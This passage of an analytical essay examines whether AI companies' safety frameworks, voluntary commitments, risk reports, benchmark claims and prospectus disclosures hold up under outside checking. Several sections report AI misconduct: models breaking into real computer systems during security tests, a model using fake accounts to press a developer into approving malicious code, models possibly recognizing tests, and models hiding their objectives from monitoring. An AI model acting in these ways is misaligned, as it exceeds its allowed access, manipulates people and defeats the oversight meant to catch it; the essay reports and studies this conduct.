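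Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so a score below 50% is not a failing grade. A company that copied the best existing approach to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more, at least on paper, without inventing anything.

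The ranking depends on judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Each score also applies only to the version assessed, so Anthropic's 34%, which is for version 2.2, includes credit for promises that version 3.0 removed.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that a framework may not describe what a company actually does, since the company might take precautions it hasn't published or fail to follow the ones it has. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the leading five, and the researchers suggest that companies may find it easier to publish promises they are less likely to have to carry out. A revised framework may not reflect a change in practice either. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", but the councils may have carried on as before.

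### When a weaker rule is a better one

Companies often say they revise their frameworks because they have learned something, and sometimes they can show what they learned. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its own policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The policy also required tests to show that the model was a safe distance from a danger threshold, but in one area the tests were not designed to do this.

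Anthropic changed several of the rules as a result. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to frequent tests rather than thorough ones. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin because nobody knew how to measure one reliably. Zhu's method counts a longer interval as a weakening even if the tests improve, which may make the public safer.

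But three extra months is much more than Anthropic needed to cover a three-day delay. Anthropic also judged for itself that its lapses posed minimal risk. A company that loosened the rule only to save money could have published the same explanation, so outsiders would need to see whether the later tests were better.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If companies were only correcting random mistakes, they should find rules that were too loose about as often as rules that were too strict. One innocent explanation is that companies promised too much at first because they did not yet know what was practical. That is plausible for documents written in 2023, when nobody had tried to follow such a policy. If it is right, outsiders should expect companies to abandon some of the strictest promises in today's frameworks, especially those that no model has yet been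 powerful enough to trigger.

Learning also doesn't explain why a company would leave a correction out of its changelog. A company that has found a better rule has good reason to describe both rules and the evidence for the change. Anthropic did much of this when it changed its testing interval. xAI did none of it when it dropped the MASK test, even though that decision may have been easier to defend than Anthropic's.

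## Do promises and claims hold up when outsiders check?

A company can write a strict safety framework and then ignore it, so outsiders also need to compare promises with conduct. One detailed comparison covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government. The White House announced the first seven signatories in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

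### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, for 480 scores in total.

One of the commitments was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies agreed that protection includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", and the researchers made this one of the indicators they scored. To score Anthropic, they gathered its policies, papers and announcements and used an AI search tool to look for more. Two researchers scored the indicator separately, each supplying a source and a quotation.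 Anthropic had described tools for managing access in its safety framework but had not specifically said that it restricted access to the weights, so it scored 0.

Anthropic may well have restricted access anyway, since a score of 0 means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and scored 0 on most of them. Wang and colleagues argue that companies should support public promises with public evidence, and that scoring only public evidence lets companies control their own scores. They accept that publishing everything about security could weaken it, but at least one company had found something it could publish for each of the three security indicators.

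The method can also be too generous. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents, so a company that exaggerated a programme could still get the point. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies' true compliance could therefore be higher or lower than their scores.

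The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Try to make models misbehave before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
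| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper reports inconsistent scores for Palantir, a software company. The introduction lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, which fits the 17% average in the abstract, but the detailed tables give it all three points. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way.

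The labelling score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without the labelling commitment, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%.

The public reporting scores are the most relevant to financial incentives. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. A critic would expect this from companies that publish whatever helps sales. However, those five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all had the staff to run such evaluations and powerful models to test, while some of the others mostly used models built by someone else.

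Small differences between companies' scores mean little. OpenAI scored only one indicator higher than Anthropic, and the two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of scores. If each scorer awarded about half the points, they would disagree 50% of the time by chance, so Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, would be about 0.51. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667, though the whole team discussed each disagreement before settling the score. The researchers attributed much of the difficulty to the commitments' vague wording. For example, nobody had defined what it takes to "empower" a trust and safety team, and only Google and Inflection received that point.

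The researchers also disagreed with some companies' claims of compliance. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only the sharing of non-public information. Salesforce took credit for paying people to report security flaws without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

Even a perfect score would not show that the promise changed a company's behavior, because a company that was already testing its models in 2022 would get the same points as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

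### Do companies write to the index?

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024, and about 40 in December 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions. The index's researchers revised the indicators between those editions, so the drop in scores may overstate how much more secretive companies became.

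The 21-point rise in the average score in 2024 is good evidence that companies tailor their disclosures to the index. That year the researchers asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and each developer disclosed new information relevant to almost 17 indicators on average. This is legitimate, because the public learned things it had not known. It would be a problem if companies answered the index's questions but stopped disclosing other information. Researchers could test for this by keeping some of the questions secret until they had finished scoring.

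The AI Safety Index has moved in the other direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the index and asks a panel of experts to grade each company. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from a C to a C+ and OpenAI's from a D+ to a C+. No company got better than a D for planning how to keep superhuman AI under control.

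Both trends could be real, because a company can improve its safety policies while saying less about its training data. The incentives also differ, since a new safety policy is easy to publish and may please regulators, while details of training data are useful to rivals and copyright lawyers.

### Staff, papers and computing power

Outsiders can also look at what companies spend on safety. In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred at most. Olson called this a rough estimate and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error.

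Any such count depends on who is considered safety staff. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work, but may also be making the product easier to sell to businesses. Security staff who prevent the theft of a dangerous model protect both the public and the company's property. In November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, but didn't say how many would do each. That move could have raised a count like Olson's considerably. Headcounts also leave out computing power, and a shortage of it can limit a research team as much as a shortage of people.

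Published research is easier to count, but the results vary widely. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published from 2017 to 2022. Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them, or about 12%, as safety and reliability research. The two groups used different definitions of safety and different collections of papers, so comparing their results does not show how safety's share of research changed over time.

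Secrecy can also raise safety's share of a company's published papers. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects, ten of them on safety. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 10% of its papers. If it instead keeps most of its commercially valuable work secret, and publishes the ten safety papers and only 20 of the others, the share rises to 33% even though the company has done no more safety research.

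A promise of resources can be precise enough to check, but usually only people inside the company can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people who knew about the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to the promised amount.

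### Could a climate index work for AI?

Julia Bingler and colleagues have automated part of this work for corporate climate promises. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and classify them as specific (such as halving emissions from a named set of factories by 2030) or vague (such as caring for the planet). Their cheap talk index is the share of a company's commitments that are vague, so a company with 30 vague commitments out of 40 would score 0.75.

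Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Cheap talk was more common among companies that disclosed climate information voluntarily and less common among those facing targeted pressure from investors. These are correlations, but they suggest that vague wording can be a warning sign about a company's conduct.

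The wording part of the method would transfer easily. Anthropic's statement that its funding "is expected to advance" safety research would count as vague, and xAI's former limit on dishonesty in the MASK test would count as specific. But if the test's critics were right, xAI would have scored well on the index for a specific promise that addressed the wrong thing.

It would be much harder to show that a cheap talk index for AI companies predicted anything. Bingler and colleagues could compare companies' words with their emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how much danger an AI company creates. Wang and colleagues' scores would be a poor substitute because they also come from the companies' documents. Only a dozen or so companies have safety frameworks, too few for the statistical methods that worked on thousands of annual reports. For now, the index would be most useful for identifying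 which promises researchers might be able to check.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company that publishes a risk report is making a claim about how dangerous its models are now. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and supported the estimate with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. Most of the others concern how well aligned the models are and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were misaligned.

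Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

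METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it judged that the models can't do enough damage. That argument may soon stop holding, since each new model weakens it. An argument based on models being well aligned and closely watched might still apply to a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read material that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Some examples in it led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold these examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But anyone who relied on the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

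This was a fairly light check. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking their review.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report. A disagreement about a threshold can matter more than one about overall risk, because thresholds are supposed to tell a company when to take more precautions.

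METR had found similar problems in the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look more reassuring. (Wang and colleagues also counted missing evidence as a "no", but in their study that made companies look worse.) METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

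Preparing for outside review can itself turn up problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had missed some transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

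The January incident took place before Anthropic published its February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and METR (2026) reviewed that report in March, but neither organization could take it into account. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in that review was about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, a concern that now looks justified.

Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later backed away from that explanation, according to complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin summarized in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

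Outside testers do not always settle what a result means. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in testing, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognize tests. If the models have only learned to recognize tests, good results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

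Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons to want other reviewers as well. But because METR is a friendly reviewer, its criticisms of Anthropic are more convincing, while its agreement that the risk is low is less convincing.

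More fundamentally, outsiders may have little to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the existing tests. METR had to judge whether an argument was good enough, rather than check a claim against a record as an accountant checks a company's stated cash against its bank balance.

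### Benchmark scores

Capability claims are easier to check because outsiders can often run the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test created by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had first tested, and OpenAI had probably given the earlier version more computing power. Both scores could therefore be correct, but customers who relied on the first would have expected too much of the released model.

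Also in April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

These cases are famous because the gaps were large, so they are a poor guide to how much companies usually exaggerate. A fair study would retest every score in a year's worth of launch announcements. Companies that sell access to their models at least know that someone will rerun the tests, while firms that exaggerate how much AI they use, a practice called "AI washing", have less reason to expect a check.

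### Were the forecasts hype?

Company leaders' predictions about AI progress have held up better than many critics expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

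The table also includes three results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compared the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
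| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (Epoch AI) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% (Epoch AI) | 82% |

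"Almost everyone" is a little too strong, since respondents to Epoch AI's survey got FrontierMath almost exactly right. But none of the forecasts in the table was too high. Todd also reports a forecast of his own that may be too high, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

The forecasters also included people who do not sell AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with others after leaving OpenAI, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Executives therefore did not need a financial motive to expect rapid progress. Anyone who dismissed their near-term predictions as a sales pitch would have badly underestimated how fast AI would advance.

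Forecasts that are "slightly too optimistic" can still be far off. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. In March 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true at Anthropic. Yet in June 2026 the company put Claude's share of the code added to its codebase at "more than 80%". The two figures may measure different things, but by the company's published number, the prediction was at least nine months late or had still not come true. Even so, the prediction was much closer to the truth than most people would have guessed in early 2025.

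An investor may not mind if a forecast comes true a year late, but the same proportional error matters more for longer forecasts, because a two-year prediction that takes three times as long comes true in six years. Nobody can yet score the leaders' boldest claims, which are about AI far beyond human ability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that most of its experts' forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those experts expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the survey. Since experts have recently been too cautious, their doubts are weaker evidence against the leaders than they would have been in 2024. But experts who underestimated AI's test scores may still be right about how quickly it will change ordinary work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects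 on GDP or employment by now.

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype are claiming both that the companies' forecasts are false and that the companies make them for money. Todd's results are strong evidence against the first claim, at least over a year or two, but little evidence against the second. Executives see their companies' unreleased models, so they ought to predict the next year's releases better than outsiders can. They also choose which predictions to publicize and when. An executive might honestly expect AI to double its score on a programming test within a year but to keep inventing legal citations. If the executive tells investors only about the programming, the forecast can come true and still leave them with too high an opinion of the product.

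Executives can also help their own forecasts come true. If predicting rapid progress persuades investors to pay for more chips, the company can use them to make that progress. The forecast would then be accurate partly because it raised money.

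## Do investors and insiders hear what the public hears?

A company could tell investors only about its models' strengths and lawmakers only about their dangers without saying anything false to either. A researcher can check for this with a matched-audience design, which compares what the same speaker tells different audiences about the same topic in the same period. If a company calls a danger serious in one document and remote in another from the same month, the difference probably isn't due to new evidence and might be due to the audience.

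When a company's statements differ between audiences, a researcher still has to work out which version the speaker believes. Internal documents are usually the better guide, because employees had to use them to make decisions.

### ExxonMobil's papers and its advertisements

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes made the best-known comparison of this kind in a 2017 study of 187 documents about climate change from the oil company ExxonMobil and its predecessors, written between 1977 and 2014. The collection consisted of 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", opinion pieces that the company paid to run in *The New York Times*. They coded whether each document accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. They found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers did, but only 12% of the advertorials. Another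 81% of the advertorials expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil objected that the study had conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Much of the early research came from Exxon, while Mobil placed the early advertorials. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 by adding more advertisements to their analysis and judging the companies separately. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

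In a 2021 study, they compared the vocabulary of 180 documents. The advertorials stood out for mentioning "risk" and consumer demand, which made climate change sound uncertain and customers sound responsible for it. A prospectus may also make dangers sound uncertain, because the law requires a company to describe them as risks.

The method would be harder to apply to AI companies. Journalists and researchers had decades of internal papers from Exxon and could check its scientists' forecasts against the temperatures that followed. Outsiders have far fewer internal papers from AI companies and cannot yet check the most serious forecasts. The expected gap between private and public statements can also be reversed. ExxonMobil's advertorials played down a danger that its scientists accepted, but critics who call AI warnings advertising suspect companies of exaggerating the danger, so they should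 expect the private documents to be calmer than the public ones.

### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, giving researchers a long document written for investors on subjects the company also writes about for the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the S-1's risk factors section, which lists what could go wrong, runs to about 69,800 words. The same section was 50,400 words for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

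ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its warning of existential risk to concerns raised inside and outside the company about advanced AI without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got around them.

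Some admissions about misaligned models are more specific. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Nolan reported that the company also said its models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

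Anthropic promised less about slowing down. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a process in which the company decides case by case whether to release a model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Anthropic also acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may improve faster than its safety measures.

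Anthropic also treated its own safety positions as a business risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company said that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential political figures and that it might face investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, or trouble getting visas for its staff. It still expected to keep speaking out. Anthropic also warned that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

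### Three passages beside the essays

Anthropic had covered several of the same subjects for the public in *When AI builds itself* in June and in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The table compares these two publications with the S-1. For the business plan and pacing, it uses Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

| Subject | To investors, October | To the public, June and September |
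|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | People have raised concerns about existential risk | Agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| AI that improves AI | A source of risk, but also the core of the business plan | A process that could outrun human control, and a reason to slow down |
| Slowing down | Outside evaluators now, but the rest only if the whole industry takes part | Outside evaluators now, with the rest depending on rivals or governments |

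The two versions differ most in tone on catastrophe. Amodei described a specific event, gave a timeframe in which it might happen, and said he feared it. The sentence in the S-1 gives no date or probability and attributes the concern to unnamed people, some of them at the company, without disclosing that the chief executive is one of them.

Anthropic described the danger of AI that improves AI in much the same way to investors and the public, but drew different conclusions from it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei's essay had given the same process as a reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want everyone to slow down and still want to win if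 nobody does. But someone who read only the essay would get a different idea of what Anthropic was trying to build than someone who read the S-1.

The prospectus matches Anthropic's public statements most closely in its passages on slowing down. Anthropic had already told the public that it would not do most of this alone, so investors heard nothing weaker. If anything, the public heard something stronger eleven days after the shares began trading, when Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay, which did not depend on rivals. If the company had decided on the delay before the sale and left it out of later versions of the prospectus, investors bought their shares thinking its plans were less cautious than they were.

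Comparing accounts of the same event can be more precise than comparing essays. In September, Anthropic told the public that its models' behaviour in the four security-test break-ins was reckless and misaligned. The following month it disclosed the incidents to investors and said, in Mills's summary, that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. These accounts can both be true, since a model can act recklessly while pursuing its assigned goal, but the statement Mills summarized is the more reassuring part of the finding.

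### The wildest risk factors, or a danger played down?

Mills called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and wrote that no other company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and also downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

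Mills compared the filing with other companies' filings, and any mention of human extinction is extreme next to a warning about competition or exchange rates. Mowshowitz wrote for people who already knew Anthropic's usual statements, and the filing is mild compared with those. Only Mowshowitz's comparison helps show whether Anthropic changes its message for investors.

Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence ABC News quoted, which begins "Concerns have been raised", fits this description. But the company stated directly that there is a risk of AI systems acting harmfully at scale on their own. It was more open about this danger than about the possibility that it might kill everyone.

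Anthropic's staff had been blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to *The State of AI*. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. *The State of AI* pointed out that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic until then, and that the company would soon have to address it in a document that its officers and directors sign.

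The softer wording counts against one version of the advertising theory. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction sold shares, it would probably have used that fear in the prospectus and the sales presentation. Instead, it opened the prospectus with cures for diseases and faster economic growth. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that Amodei said in the video for prospective investors that the company could help to "create an age of miracles" and that it had to manage the risks carefully. Anthropic evidently expected the benefits of AI to attract investors more than the dangers would, though it might still use fear to attract customers or staff.

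### How the law changes the wording

Securities law gives companies good reasons to write a frightening prospectus whatever they believe. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Suing over a risk the company described is much harder than suing over one it left out, so a company can add a paragraph of unnecessary warnings to reduce the risk of a lawsuit that could cost it billions. A later law protects many honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but it does not cover a company's first share sale.

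The subject also has to be harm to investors, because a prospectus exists to tell shareholders how they could lose money. Chakravorti objected that Anthropic had listed the damage AI might do as a cost to itself and largely ignored the harm to others. The company mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of their skills. That is a fair criticism of what the public learns from prospectuses, but weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding something. An essay about danger to humanity and a risk factor about danger to the share price are not quite on the same topic, so comparing them fails one of the conditions of the matched-audience design.

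Another condition is harder to meet because many people shape a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two outside law firms and the company's own lawyers. The banks selling the shares can also be liable for the prospectus's contents. Even if Amodei wanted to write that AI might well kill everyone, others could ask for a sentence that was easier to defend in court. Semafor had already asked how the lawyers would handle this in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

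Much of the wording is standard too. Mowshowitz called most S-1s "repetitious boilerplate", and Quantinuum, which isn't known for warnings of doom, wrote 50,400 words about risk. Coders should give more weight to statements that something has already happened than to statements that it might. US courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as only possible when it had already come true, so lawyers are careful about the difference between "may" and "has". In Anthropic's statement that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" political criticism, most of the information is in "have attracted".

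Other rules affect what executives say outside the prospectus. Before a company files publicly, it generally may not offer its shares to the public, and regulators count publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Written sales material remains restricted until the regulator clears the filing. Companies may usually keep giving customers ordinary factual information, and another rule protects most statements that are made more than 30 days before the filing and do not mention the sale.

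These rules should make executives boast less as a sale approaches, which could hide a financial motive. They might also make executives warn less, because lawyers prefer them to stay silent. Amodei still published the September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If the essay had been a disguised advertisement for the shares, its lawyers would have had an unusually strong reason to object.

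One way around the problem is to compare documents that fall under the same law. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also filed a prospectus in 2026, and OpenAI will have to publish one if it goes public. If two companies build similar models under the same liability rules and only one mentions extinction, the law doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's future annual reports will allow another comparison, because the same company will be writing without a share sale to promote.

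### How other companies write about AI risk

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) provides a rough baseline from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Jaworski and Sutton searched the reports for AI terms and extracted each passage with the paragraphs around it. A language model then labelled the passages by whether they described a use of AI, a risk, a supplier, or harm that AI had already done.

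The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. To find out how much this told readers, Jaworski and Sutton had the model rate each passage on a three-point scale:

1. A boilerplate passage could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as one saying that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business.
2. A moderate passage identifies an area of risk, such as new AI regulation, but does not explain how the harm would come about or what the company is doing about it.
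3. A substantive passage does both. Their example is a company that has spent £5 million bringing three high-risk systems into line with EU law by a set date.

Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk substantively, or roughly one in ten of those that mentioned it. Jaworski and Sutton also cite a study of more than 30,000 US filings, which found that mentions of AI risk likewise grew quickly but were generic.

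The model's labels are reasonably good for counting mentions. In a check against 474 passages, the model found 97% of those that a human reader had labelled as AI risk, and 82% of its own AI-risk labels were correct. Agreement about the type of risk was much lower. Only one person read the passages, and the final answers came from reviewing each disagreement with the model, which may have inflated the model's scores.

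By this standard, Anthropic's sentence about existential risk is moderate at best, because it names a danger but no specific control. The account of models undermining safety research explains how the harm would happen, which most companies don't do. Disclosing past incidents is rarer still. Only seven reports in the UK collection described specific harm that AI had already caused, while Anthropic told investors about four break-ins by its own models. However, most of the British companies only use AI and may have had no such incident to report.

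Jaworski and Sutton give each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a 94-page section with ten alarming, specific paragraphs and a hundred generic ones would count as boilerplate. This rule suits a survey of thousands of companies, but a study of Anthropic would have to score each passage separately. It would also need new categories, because human extinction is not among the observatory's ten types of risk, which include cybersecurity and damage to a company's reputation.

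### What insiders wrote and said

A prospectus is public, so comparing it with an essay cannot show what a company says in private. To learn that, outsiders depend mostly on lawsuits, leaks and staff who are willing to talk.

The lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* produced the closest thing to Exxon's internal papers. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, accused its leaders of abandoning that purpose, and both sides released old messages to support their case. Some show a clear gap between public and private statements. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. About three weeks later, in an email to which Musk replied "Yup," its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told colleagues that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer, although sharing everything would help with recruitment for now.

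In 2017, while OpenAI was publicly a nonprofit, Greg Brockman worried in his private notes that if its leaders professed commitment to that structure and changed it three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. Even so, the notes are better evidence of what Brockman thought than a press release would be, because he didn't write them for the public.

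The messages do not show leaders privately dismissing the danger. In May 2015, three months after his public warning about superhuman AI, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". These emails are consistent with his public warning, but Altman was seeking support from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so they were not entirely private thoughts.

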